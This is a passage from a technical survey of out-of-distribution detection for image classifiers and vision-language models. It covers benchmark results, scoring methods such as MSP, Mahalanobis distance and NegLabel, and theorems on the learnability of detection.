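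The paper's remedy was NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes. Its creators inspected every image themselves and removed doubtful ones. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger hand-curated set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images in 637 classes.

NINCO's separate classes show where a detector fails. The best detector in the study, a Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained vision transformer, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often mistook for sea lions. It also accepted 84% of doughnuts (confused with bagels) and 73% of chicken quesadillas (confused with burritos). A similar transformer trained with "fur seal" as a class identified 92% of the fur seals, so it is possible to distinguish them.

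On NINCO, the benefit of higher accuracy depended on the detector. The MSP's errors fell roughly in line with rising accuracy. With the best detector for each network, this relationship disappeared, and all the networks trained only on the 1,000 ImageNet classes did about equally well.

### OpenOOD and the missing winner

Published results had been hard to compare because test sets, tuning and training differed, so *OpenOOD v1.5* tested about 40 methods under common conditions. It has four sets of known classes: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Methods that need tuning use OOD images whose classes do not appear in the test. For ImageNet, the near-OOD datasets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD datasets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

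These are the AUROCs of some post-hoc detectors, with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| OpenMax | 0.876 | 0.896 | 0.748 | 0.893 |
| Maximum logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
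| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

No method was best on every dataset. ASH was the best of these on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, while nearest neighbours did well on CIFAR-10 but came last on near-OOD ImageNet images. On ImageNet, the best results beat the MSP's by 10 percentage points on far-OOD images but by only 2 on near-OOD images. *OpenOOD v1.5* suggests that researchers had mostly designed their methods with far-OOD images in mind.

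The benchmark also has a version that counts corrupted, redrawn and newly collected images of known classes as in-distribution. In this version, the MSP's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet fell from 0.760 to 0.608, and most other detectors also lost more than 0.10. Many detectors evidently respond to a change in how images look even when the class is familiar.

Researchers continue to use OpenOOD to test new detectors. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) divide each class's training images into clusters and record the lowest and highest value of every monitored activation in each cluster. One version of their score counts how many of a new image's activations fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting cluster in the predicted class. This needs less storage than nearest-neighbour methods and does not require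 the activations to follow a bell curve.

### Open-set and OOD methods on common ground

Wang, Vaze and Han tested methods from open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection on both kinds of benchmark. On small datasets, methods that did well on one kind usually did well on the other, and the maximum logit and energy were the most reliable scores. Outlier exposure raised the maximum logit's average AUROC on six OOD datasets from 0.944 to 0.986. On four open-set tests, it raised the average from 0.903 to 0.936, but on the hardest of them, Tiny ImageNet, it lowered the AUROC from 0.813 to 0.802.

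The advantage disappeared on larger images and more similar classes. With a ResNet-50 and the maximum logit, the AUROCs on the hard splits of the Semantic Shift Benchmark were:

| Known classes | Ordinary training | Outliers from Places | Outliers from YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.726 |
| Birds | 0.793 | 0.738 | 0.703 |
| Cars | 0.822 | 0.787 | 0.713 |
| Aircraft | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.666 |

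YFCC15M is a collection of about 15 million web photographs. Wang and colleagues found that exposure works best when the training outliers resemble the test images, as they do on the small tests, which agrees with the evidence in Section 6. Exposure may also work less well with YFCC15M because millions of general photographs must include many birds, cars and aircraft, so training on them as outliers would teach the network to be uncertain about its own classes.

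Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy and detection performance were positively correlated on small datasets but negatively correlated on large ones. In one of their small experiments, Mixup, a training technique that blends pairs of images and their labels, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.5% to 95.8%. But the energy score's average AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.835 on the six OOD datasets, and hardly changed on the open-set tests. Wang and colleagues suggest that Mixup spreads confidence over two classes and so reduces the magnitudes that the energy score relies on.

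### How the training recipe changes the ranking

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) isolated the effect of training by testing 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways. The eight OOD test sets ranged from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level reached by the original training recipe, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was −0.08, so higher accuracy no longer brought better detection on average, though the correlation is too weak to show that accuracy itself is harmful. Most of the less accurate networks had undergone adversarial training, which makes networks resistant to small malicious changes in their inputs, so the initial rise may partly reflect that training.

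Accuracy also affects AUROC in a simple mechanical way. If a is the classifier's accuracy, then

AUROC = a · AUROC_right + (1 − a) · AUROC_wrong

where the two AUROCs compare OOD images with correctly and incorrectly classified ID images. For the MSP, Krumpl and colleagues measured 0.907 and 0.677, because it gives low scores to images that the network gets wrong. Raising accuracy from 76% to 86% would therefore raise its AUROC from 0.852 to 0.875 even if the network became no better at recognising unknown classes. For nearest neighbours, with 0.891 and 0.840, the gain would be only 0.005. At the MSP's rate, the 20-point rise in accuracy in Vaze and colleagues' Tiny ImageNet experiment would explain about 5 of the 14 points gained in AUROC. The rest presumably came from better features and scoring.

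The match between network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did separately. Its share rose to 33% when the near-OOD sets, on which every detector did poorly, were excluded. ReAct and SCALE, a method related to ASH, worked best on networks trained with the original recipe and lost much of their advantage under recipes that change the pattern of activations. Mixup and similar techniques made the features sparser and the top logits more alike, which made ID and OOD images harder to separate.

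SCALE still had the best average rank, followed by GRAM, which compares statistics of the activations at many layers. GRAM's results varied much less between networks, but in *OpenOOD v1.5* it had been one of the weakest detectors on ImageNet, with AUROCs of 0.617 on near-OOD and 0.797 on far-OOD images. Detectors that use early layers, as GRAM does, may have an advantage on the digits and synthetic images that Krumpl and colleagues used, so even an average over 56 networks depends on the choice of test sets.

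Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, asked whether measurements of a trained network can predict which detectors will work well on it. They compared 22 scores, mainly on small images, and used CLIP to sort the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups. On convolutional networks, the energy and maximum-logit scores did best on near-OOD images, and scores based on distances or angles between features improved as the images became less similar to the training data. On fine-tuned vision transformers, scores based on reconstruction errors or on residuals like ViM's were among the best.

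The predictor uses eight measures of how tightly each class's features gather around their mean, how evenly the means are spread and how well they line up with the weights of the last layer. It was trained on networks of one convolutional design and then used to choose a shortlist of about eight detectors for each network of another design. On near-OOD images, the best detector on the shortlist fell short of the best of all 22 by 0.93 on Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's error scale, compared with 2.08 for the best fixed detector.

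But a shortlist of eight has eight chances to include a good detector, and a random shortlist of that size had a shortfall of 1.46. A user would still have to choose a detector from the list. On 47 ImageNet networks, the predicted shortlists were no better than random ones. Measuring the features can evidently help to choose a detector for closely related networks, but there is not yet a general rule.

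### Near-OOD scores today

The best near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet in *OpenOOD v1.5* was 0.822, from combining ASH with AugMix, which trains the network on blends of altered copies of the same image. AugMix also raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6%, so some ways of improving a classifier do help detection. Contamination in SSB-hard probably lowers the AUROC, but clean test images, such as NINCO's doughnuts and fur seals, are difficult too.

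Training with outlier exposure gave a near-OOD AUROC of 0.948 on CIFAR-10 and 0.883 on CIFAR-100, though some of the test images closely resembled the training outliers. Without training outliers, the best method on CIFAR-10 reached 0.927, and the maximum logit reached 0.811 on CIFAR-100. With 200 ImageNet classes, Wan and colleagues' best near-OOD FPR95 was still 50.8%. Some networks pretrained on larger collections do better.

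## Large pretrained image models and image-text models, 2021 to 2026

Most of the networks in the earlier sections learned their features from images of the known classes, sometimes with outliers added. From about 2021, researchers more often started from a network pretrained on a much larger collection. Such a network may have features for objects outside the known classes, but its training data may also have included the classes that a test treats as unknown.

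### Pretraining on many more classes

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100. The OOD images came from CIFAR-10, a difficult test on which the best earlier AUROC was about 0.85. The first five rows below show their results, and the last two test the effect of labels in pretraining:

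| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT with ResNet-50 input layers | 91.7% | 0.962 | 0.921 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.0% | 0.955 | 0.919 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 0.953 | 0.902 |
| Large ResNet | 91.6% | 0.901 | 0.837 |
| Smaller ResNet | 87.0% | 0.817 | 0.812 |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 0.931 | 0.888 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained without labels | 89.0% | 0.888 | 0.813 |

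For comparison, the researchers tried the task themselves and estimated a human AUROC of 0.96.

Broader features help because a network trained only on CIFAR-100 needs just enough information to separate 100 classes. It can rely on simple cues that work on the training data but may not distinguish a turtle from a car. Separating 21,000 classes requires many more distinctions. In an example from Fort and colleagues, a pretrained ViT already gave cars, turtles and sunflowers different features, but the Mahalanobis distance didn't clearly identify the cars as outliers until fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 gathered the known classes into tighter clusters.

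Pretraining and accuracy don't fully explain detection performance, since the large ResNet was as accurate as the best ViT but worse at detecting CIFAR-10. Results also vary between runs. When *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) repeated the ViT-B/16 experiment five times, the AUROC averaged 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.079. The best run reached 0.952, close to the published 0.955, so someone who fine-tunes a single network should expect a lower AUROC than the published one.

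Pretraining also helped on the bacterial DNA from Section 4. Fort and colleagues trained a transformer first to fill in missing letters in DNA sequences, then to recognise the ten known classes. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.648 to 0.775. But the pretraining data included unlabelled DNA from the validation set, which contains other bacteria outside the known classes.

### Matching an image with class names

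CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million captioned images to give an image and its caption similar vectors. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector with those of phrases such as "this is a photo of a dog" and picks the most similar phrase. A user can therefore build a classifier from a list of class names, without any training images.

The classifier still has to pick a name from the list. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, therefore proposed a score called maximum concept matching (MCM). If s_i is the cosine similarity between the image and the name of class i, then

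S_MCM(x) = max_i exp(s_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

This is the MSP with similarities in place of logits, and Ming and colleagues set the temperature τ to 1. CLIP's similarities differ so little that this temperature is high for them, so the score mostly measures how far the top similarity rises above the average, as with ODIN in Section 3. For example, with four names, a known image might have similarities of 0.26, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.14, and an unfamiliar one 0.27, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.22. The unfamiliar image has the higher top similarity but the lower MCM, 25.9% against 27.3%.

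On ImageNet, with plants, scenes and textures as OOD images, MCM had an average FPR95 of 42.7%, compared with 69.1% for the top similarity alone. With a larger CLIP model, MCM's FPR95 fell to 38.2%. Training a new last layer on ImageNet raised the larger model's accuracy from 73.3% to 84.1%. With the resulting classifier, MSP had an FPR95 of 53.7%, but the energy score outperformed MCM at 29.4%. MCM's main advantage is therefore that it needs no training for a new list of classes.

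### Names of things the image should not show

Fort and colleagues had already found that giving CLIP the names of unknown classes can help it detect them. With only the CIFAR-100 names, CLIP distinguished CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.695, and adding the ten CIFAR-10 names raised this to 0.947. This method requires knowing in advance what the unknown images will show.

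Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, avoid this requirement by taking thousands of names from WordNet, a large database of English words. Their method, NegLabel, works as follows:

1. Compare each noun and adjective in WordNet with all the known class names, using CLIP's text encoder.
2. Keep the 10,000 words least similar to the known names as negative labels. To stop one odd class name from deciding the matter, measure each word's similarity at the 95th percentile across the known names instead of at the maximum.
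3. Score an image by the share of its total match that goes to the known names:

S(x) = Σ_known exp(s_i/τ) / (Σ_known exp(s_i/τ) + Σ_negative exp(s_j/τ))

4. To limit the effect of chance matches, divide the negative labels into 100 groups, compute the score with each group separately and average the results.

Here τ is 0.01, so small differences in similarity change the score a lot. If the best-matching known name has a similarity of 0.22, one negative label has 0.25 and all other matches are negligible, the score is 1/(1 + e³), or about 5%. Swapping the two similarities raises the score to about 95%. The negative labels are words that serve the same purpose as the outlier images in Section 6.

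Jiang and colleagues count label matches to explain why using many negative labels helps. Suppose each negative label independently matches 1% of known images and 1.2% of OOD images. With 1,000 labels, known images average 10 matches and OOD images average 12, giving an AUROC of about 0.67. With 10,000 labels, the averages are 100 and 120, and the AUROC rises to about 0.91 because the random variation grows more slowly than the gap between the averages.

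Real labels overlap in meaning, and those added later are closer to the known classes. On ImageNet, the AUROC was 0.916 with 1,000 labels, 0.942 with 10,000 and 0.927 with 50,000. With 10,000 labels, the FPR95 was 25.4%, compared with 34.7% for randomly chosen words. It was 1.9% on photographs of plants and 43.6% on textures. WordNet's many plant names probably explain part of this difference.

In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024), Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues found that simply adding class names to the list worsened both recognition of known objects and rejection of unknown ones. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that the usual rules for selecting names measure meaning inaccurately, and it corrects for the resulting bias.

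### Current results with CLIP

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, point out that CLIP learned to compare images with text, whereas NegLabel selects its words by comparing text with text. Their method, InterNeg, averages the image vectors of 16 examples from each known class. It accepts a word only if the word is less similar to each class's average than that class's own name is.

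InterNeg also learns during testing. When an image scores as clearly OOD, the method searches for an artificial text vector that matches the image and can add that vector to the negative labels. On the four OOD datasets that Jiang and colleagues used, the new selection rule alone lowered NegLabel's average FPR95 from 25.4% to 24.1%, and learning from test images lowered it further to 14.0%. This learning adapts the detector to the OOD dataset it is being tested on, which can inflate results (Section 6), although InterNeg receives no labels for the test images.

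With CLIP ViT-B/16 and the ImageNet classes, InterNeg had these results on the OpenOOD datasets:

| OOD images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.997 | 0.4% |
| Textures | 0.967 | 18.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 0.937 | 32.3% |
| NINCO | 0.842 | 60.9% |
| SSB-hard | 0.802 | 70.0% |

The hand-checked NINCO images contain no known classes, so test-set contamination cannot explain the 60.9%. The average AUROC on the two near-OOD sets, NINCO and SSB-hard, was 0.822, compared with 0.752 for NegLabel and 0.601 for MCM. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet had already reached the same score in *OpenOOD v1.5* by combining ASH with AugMix. CLIP therefore offers flexibility but no clear gain in near-OOD detection.

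In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), Noda, Miyai and colleagues found that the usual tests had become too easy to be useful for comparing recent methods. On their three harder benchmarks, no CLIP-based method was consistently best.

### Off the list or new to the model?

CLIP was almost certainly trained on pictures of many of the "unknown" objects in these tests. Ming and colleagues acknowledge this by defining OOD relative to the listed classes, "not the data distribution during pre-training". That definition often fits what a user needs, since a classifier of car models should reject a boat even if CLIP was trained on pictures of boats. But success on such a test does not show that the model can detect inputs outside its pretraining data.

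NegLabel depends on prior knowledge, because a negative label helps only if CLIP associates the word with the right kind of image. If a completely new object is equally similar to every known name and negative label, its score depends only on how many there are of each. With 1,000 known names and 10,000 negative labels, the score is 1,000/11,000, or 9%. With the method's usual groups of 100 negative labels, it is 1,000/1,100, or 91%.

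Earlier exposure to an unknown class can make detection either easier or harder. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with and without labels. They trained only a new last layer on CIFAR-100 and used the MSP to detect two kinds of OOD images. The first was CIFAR-10, whose small images look unlike the pretraining data, and the second was new photographs of 30 ImageNet classes:

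| Network | Labels in pretraining? | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | yes | 73.8% | 0.739 | 0.800 |
| ResNet-50 (MoCo v2) | no | 71.9% | 0.692 | 0.492 |
| ViT-S | yes | 75.7% | 0.757 | 0.895 |
| ViT-S (iBOT) | no | 78.5% | 0.744 | 0.555 |

When pretrained without labels, the ViT detected the ImageNet classes at close to chance level, even though it was more accurate on CIFAR-100. Miyai and colleagues explain that pretraining with labels gathers each ImageNet class into a tight cluster, which tends to stay outside the regions that the new last layer assigns to known classes. Without labels, the images of a class are more scattered, so some fall inside those regions. They also report the same weakness in CLIP.

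Li and colleagues compared 54 ImageNet classifiers and found the favourable effect. The MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, the hand-curated set from Section 7, rose sharply for the best networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, with almost no change in accuracy. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21k, so these networks had already trained on labelled images of the "unknown" classes. The same may be true of the networks Fort and colleagues tested, since ImageNet-21k includes animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10.

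*OODBench* (2026) likewise argues that researchers can no longer assume that unknown test classes were absent from training. In *What Remains OOD?* (2026), Luo, Yang and colleagues therefore define OOD separately for each model. A concept counts as recognised in an image if the similarity between the image and the concept's name exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that only about 5% of ordinary reference images exceed it for any of 553 concept names.

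A test of 37 image-text models used 560 concepts, including recent, fictional and culturally specific ones. No model reached 80% accuracy in recognising the intended concept across all the images, or 60% on a harder subset. Accuracy did not rise steadily with newer models. On the harder subset, it averaged 48.4% for models released in 2022, 41.1% for 2023 and 52.4% for 2025.

These figures do not directly measure novelty. Luo and colleagues chose the harder subset for its low similarity scores under one CLIP model, and they kept some web-search results that may not show the intended concept. A low score can therefore result from a poor image, an unusual viewpoint or a concept the model never learned.

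### How far larger models have closed the gap

Li and colleagues also compared 12 networks of increasing size, from a ResNet-18 to the giant version of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels on internet-scale data. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on features from both ID and OOD images to estimate how much error would remain with the best use of those features. On ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD, this error fell very slowly as the networks grew and was still above 5% for the largest DINOv2 model, which corresponds to an AUROC below 0.95. They argue that no detector using only those features could remove it.

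Existing detectors did worse than this limit at every model size. The maximum logit improved with scale, as its FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD fell from 80.4% with a ResNet-50 to 44.8% with the largest DINOv2 model. Even with that model, it accepted nearly half of the unknown images, some of which DINOv2 may have seen in training.

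## What a classifier's features can and cannot reveal, 2022 to 2026

Unknown inputs may be hard to detect partly because the training data contain no examples of what a detector should reject, and partly because a classifier's features only have to separate the known classes. Researchers have studied the first problem mainly with theorems and the second mainly with experiments.

### Why the training data cannot settle the question

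Suppose, as in Section 1, that the training data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that half of all new inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD). If the OOD inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, an input of 0 has a 91% chance of being OOD, so a detector should reject it. If they instead follow a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, the same input has a less than 0.001% chance of being OOD, so a detector should accept it.

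The training data are the same in both cases, so a detector that learns only from them must make the same decision in both and will be wrong in one. Rejecting zero doesn't solve the problem, because the narrow curve could be centred on any other number, and a detector that guarded against every such curve would have to reject every input.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, turned this kind of difficulty into theorems. They consider pairs of sources, one in-distribution (ID) and one OOD. A learning algorithm receives n labelled examples from the ID source and returns a rule h, which gives every input a known class or the label "OOD". If a share α of new inputs is OOD, the rule's error is

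R_α(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)

where R_in is its error on ID inputs and R_out is the share of OOD inputs that it fails to flag. Detection is learnable for a collection of pairs if one algorithm works for all of them. As n grows, its average error must approach the lowest error that any available rule can reach, at a rate that holds for the whole collection. The algorithm doesn't know α or which pair it faces.

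Ordinary classification is learnable for every possible data source if the available rules have a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of their flexibility. Fang and colleagues prove that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is not learnable across all pairs of in-distribution and OOD sources unless the available rules all agree on which inputs are OOD.

Overlap between the sources is one cause. Since the training data contain no OOD inputs, the algorithm's choice of rule cannot depend on α. The error of any fixed rule changes along a straight line as α rises, so learnability requires that the lowest achievable error does too:

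min R_α(h) = (1 − α) · min R_in(h) + α · min R_out(h)

Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and OOD inputs between 1 and 3. Accepting everything makes R_in zero and rejecting everything makes R_out zero, so the right-hand side is always zero. But the lowest achievable error is 5% when α is 10%, and 25% when α is 50%, because inputs between 1 and 2 could come from either source. The best rule accepts these inputs when OOD inputs are rare and rejects them when OOD inputs are common.

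Even when the two sources do not overlap, detection is not learnable for the collection of all such pairs if the rules meet two mild conditions and have a finite VC dimension, as those of a neural network of fixed size usually do. The longer *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) contains the same theorem.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove a stronger result that holds for any detection rule, even if the learner can collect any number of examples before stopping. For pairs of in-distribution and OOD distributions that do not overlap, no learner can guarantee an average error below α(1 − α), where α is the fraction of inputs that are OOD. When 10% of inputs are OOD, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from accepting every input.

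Infinitely many ID sources fit any finite set of examples, and an input that is OOD for one source may be ID for another. The same proof refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is sufficient when some available rule makes no errors. The counterexample uses rules that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one, and a finite sample of accepted numbers is not enough to identify the exception.

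### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Garov and Chaudhuri then add assumptions about the supports of the two sources. They distinguish uniform learnability, where a limit on the number of examples needed is known in advance, from non-uniform learnability, where the number may depend on the ID source:

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| The supports do not overlap | no | no |
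| The supports are more than a known distance τ apart | yes | if the ID support has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the ID or OOD density changes only gradually | yes | if the ID support has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the ID support is convex | no (in two or more dimensions) | no |
| The same, and the ID source has a density | yes | no |

Their basic procedure accepts an input only if it could not be OOD under any pair of sources that fits the examples. If the ID and OOD supports are more than τ apart, the learner can accept everything within τ of a training example, which makes it a nearest-neighbour detector with threshold τ. It never accepts an OOD input, but it rejects some ID inputs until the examples cover the ID support.

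Covering the support may take a great many examples. If τ is 0.1 and ID inputs can fall anywhere in a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, covering the cube takes almost 4 billion examples, because a ball of radius 0.1 fills less than a billionth of it.

If the ID support is convex, the learner can accept every input inside the smallest convex shape that contains the examples. This fails if nearly all ID inputs lie exactly on a circle, because the shape is then a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners. Requiring the ID distribution to have a density excludes such cases.

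Fang and colleagues found another condition that digital images meet, at least formally. For sufficiently large fully connected networks, and detectors that use their maximum softmax probability (MSP) or energy, detection is learnable for all non-overlapping pairs if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. There are 256^3,072 possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10, or about 10^7,398, which is a finite number. But the guarantee concerns what happens as n grows without limit, and it may require a number of examples comparable to the number of possible images, so it provides almost no information about a training set of 50,000.

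These theorems show that successful detection depends on assumptions about OOD inputs that ID data cannot confirm. They do not show that detection fails on a particular task. For one fixed pair of sources that do not overlap, a perfect rule exists, and an algorithm could return it. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data and benchmarks happen to have favourable properties.

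The assumptions must also hold in the space where the detector measures distance. Photographs of cats and dogs may be well separated as images but have the same features in a particular network.

### Unusual features and uncertain labels

A feature distance measures how unusual an input's features are, and a confidence score measures how clearly one known label fits better than the others. Li and colleagues argue that neither measures whether the input comes from a different source than the training data, and that small changes to the scores cannot fix this. The title of the conference version, *Position* (2025), limits the claim to supervised classifiers.

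Their clearest example of a distance score failing is the network from Section 1 that learned to classify airplanes, cats and trucks. It was about 95% accurate on those classes, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, so the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537. A confidence score would not recover the difference either, because the logits depend on the same features.

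In a similar test, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks. Its confidence on the dogs was almost indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks. These networks had only two or three classes, so they show the problem at its most severe.

The opposite mistake occurs when an ID input has several correct labels. Suppose a photograph shows a keyboard and a mouse, and the classifier was trained on both classes. Splitting the probability evenly between the two labels is sensible, but it gives an MSP of 50%, so a detector may flag the photograph as novel. Many ImageNet photographs show more than one known class. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find them, and showed that several confidence scores indicated much more uncertainty for these images than for other ID images. The AUROC for separating them from the unknown classes of ImageNet-OOD was only about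 0.6.

Section 2's distinction between ambiguity and novelty therefore matters for real photographs. In principle, a detector could use the energy score to make this distinction, accepting an ambiguous image with two high logits and rejecting an image whose logits are all low. But ordinary training does not fix the overall level of the logits (Section 5), so real images won't necessarily follow this pattern.

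Li and colleagues also measured how often confidence scores accept unknown images. They tested 14 networks with ImageNet as the ID data and ImageNet-OOD, textures, and photographs of plants and animals as the OOD data. The MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the averages for the maximum logit, energy and entropy (which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread) were also above 60%. On striped textures, the scores performed close to chance.

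They also found high error rates on text. They tested BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On sentence pairs based on image captions, its FPR95 was between 95.0% and 95.7%, no better than guessing. This is weaker evidence of failure because those pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, so a confident answer may well be correct. A dataset adapted from question answering is a better test of novelty because it involves a different task, and BART's FPR95 on it was between 82.6% and 88.4%.

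### How much information the features contain

A detector can fail because the features lack the necessary information or because the detector uses them badly. To estimate each part, Li and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance with an oracle, the linear classifier from Section 8 that learns from both ID and OOD features. They also gave the distance an unfair advantage by letting it use only the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that worked best for the OOD dataset in question. If A is the AUROC of the ordinary distance, A_dir the AUROC with the chosen directions and A_oracle that of the oracle, then

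1 − A = (1 − A_oracle) + (A_dir − A) + (A_oracle − A_dir)

The first term on the right is the error from indistinguishable features, the second is the error from irrelevant features, and the last is the error from all other causes. For example, if the AUROCs were 0.75, 0.87 and 0.92, the total error of 0.25 would consist of 0.08 from indistinguishable features, 0.12 from irrelevant ones and 0.05 from other causes.

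On four ImageNet networks, choosing the directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, this closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. However, the 32 directions that were best for detecting the unknown classes of ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures, plants and animals. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which are meant to find the useful directions from in-distribution data alone, improved detection little or not at all on the transformers.

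The oracle's error estimates what remains after the best linear use of the features, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling it irreducible. The oracle is limited to a flat boundary, whereas the Mahalanobis distance can produce a curved one. In Section 4's example with 3,072 numbers, the ID and OOD inputs have the same mean and differ only in their spread. A linear classifier cannot do better than chance there, but distance from the centre separates the two almost perfectly. A different detector could therefore do better than the oracle, and one that also used earlier layers would have more information.

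The oracle may also overstate how much a practical detector could gain. Lee and Kang's linear fit on all features in Section 6 is much the same kind of classifier. When it was trained without the test dataset on ImageNet, it lost about three-quarters of its advantage over the score that requires no fitting.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, independently found a similar gap. Balachandran switched off parts of a network's attention and recorded how its output features responded. In 19 tests across seven datasets, a linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD examples could use these records to separate the two, with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector fitted only to ID data matched the classifier.

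The gap varied a lot. For a held-out class of office memos, the classifier scored 0.985 and an ordinary Mahalanobis distance scored 0.937. For a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, the classifier scored 0.882 and the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

The detector based on these responses at first had an AUROC of only 0.326 on the memos. Balachandran traced this to a fault in the test. The network had trained on memos, so the detector counted them as familiar. After retraining without them, the AUROC was 0.911. Balachandran presents the finding that an extremely low score can result from the test's design as a complement to Li and colleagues' argument.

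Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove that under certain conditions a classifier loses information about where its inputs come from. Suppose a network is trained to classify diseases using only X-rays, and the properties that make an image an X-ray are independent of those that distinguish the diseases. If the network keeps only the information it needs for the labels, it discards everything that identifies X-rays, so its features cannot show that a photograph of a dog is not an X-ray.

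Real networks compress their inputs less completely than this. On single-domain datasets, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, a fine-tuned ResNet accepted 38.9% of images from other domains (its FPR95), whereas guessing would accept 95%. Nearest-neighbour distances in a pretrained network without fine-tuning lowered this to 0.9%, but accepted 79.7% of images that showed new classes within the familiar domain. The researchers therefore use pretrained features to check the domain and the classifier's own features to look for new classes. These results support the view that training discards useful information, but also show that a second network can supply some of it.

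### Why the same detectors score well on far-OOD tests

Some of the detectors that Li and colleagues criticise have high published scores. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, the maximum logit detector had an AUROC of 0.896 on far-OOD images for classifiers trained on ImageNet. Jaziri and colleagues repeat the argument that classifiers confuse label uncertainty with novelty, but in their own CIFAR-10 tests the usual detectors had high AUROCs.

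The choice of measure explains part of this. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 ranks nine in ten pairs of ID and OOD inputs correctly. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, that detector has an FPR95 of 43%, meaning it accepts 43% of OOD inputs when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs.

Results also vary with the dataset and network. Across Li and colleagues' 14 networks, the maximum logit's FPR95 ranged from 34.4% to 62.4% on textures and from 44.8% to 84.6% on ImageNet-OOD. Krumpl and colleagues found that results also depend heavily on the match between network and detector. The average, above 60%, could therefore be quite different for another selection of networks and datasets.

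A score that measures something other than novelty can still be useful, because unknown inputs often have unusual features or uncertain labels. This connection can be strong enough to help detect far-OOD images, which look nothing like the training classes. The larger experiments show that it is often weak for similar classes, and the small experiments with dogs show that it can fail completely.

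Li and colleagues also object to using a classifier's predictions to detect covariate shift, because engineers design networks and alter training images to keep predictions the same when an object moves or the picture becomes noisy. They recommend first deciding whether a system should cope with a change or report it.

### Does model uncertainty vanish with more data?

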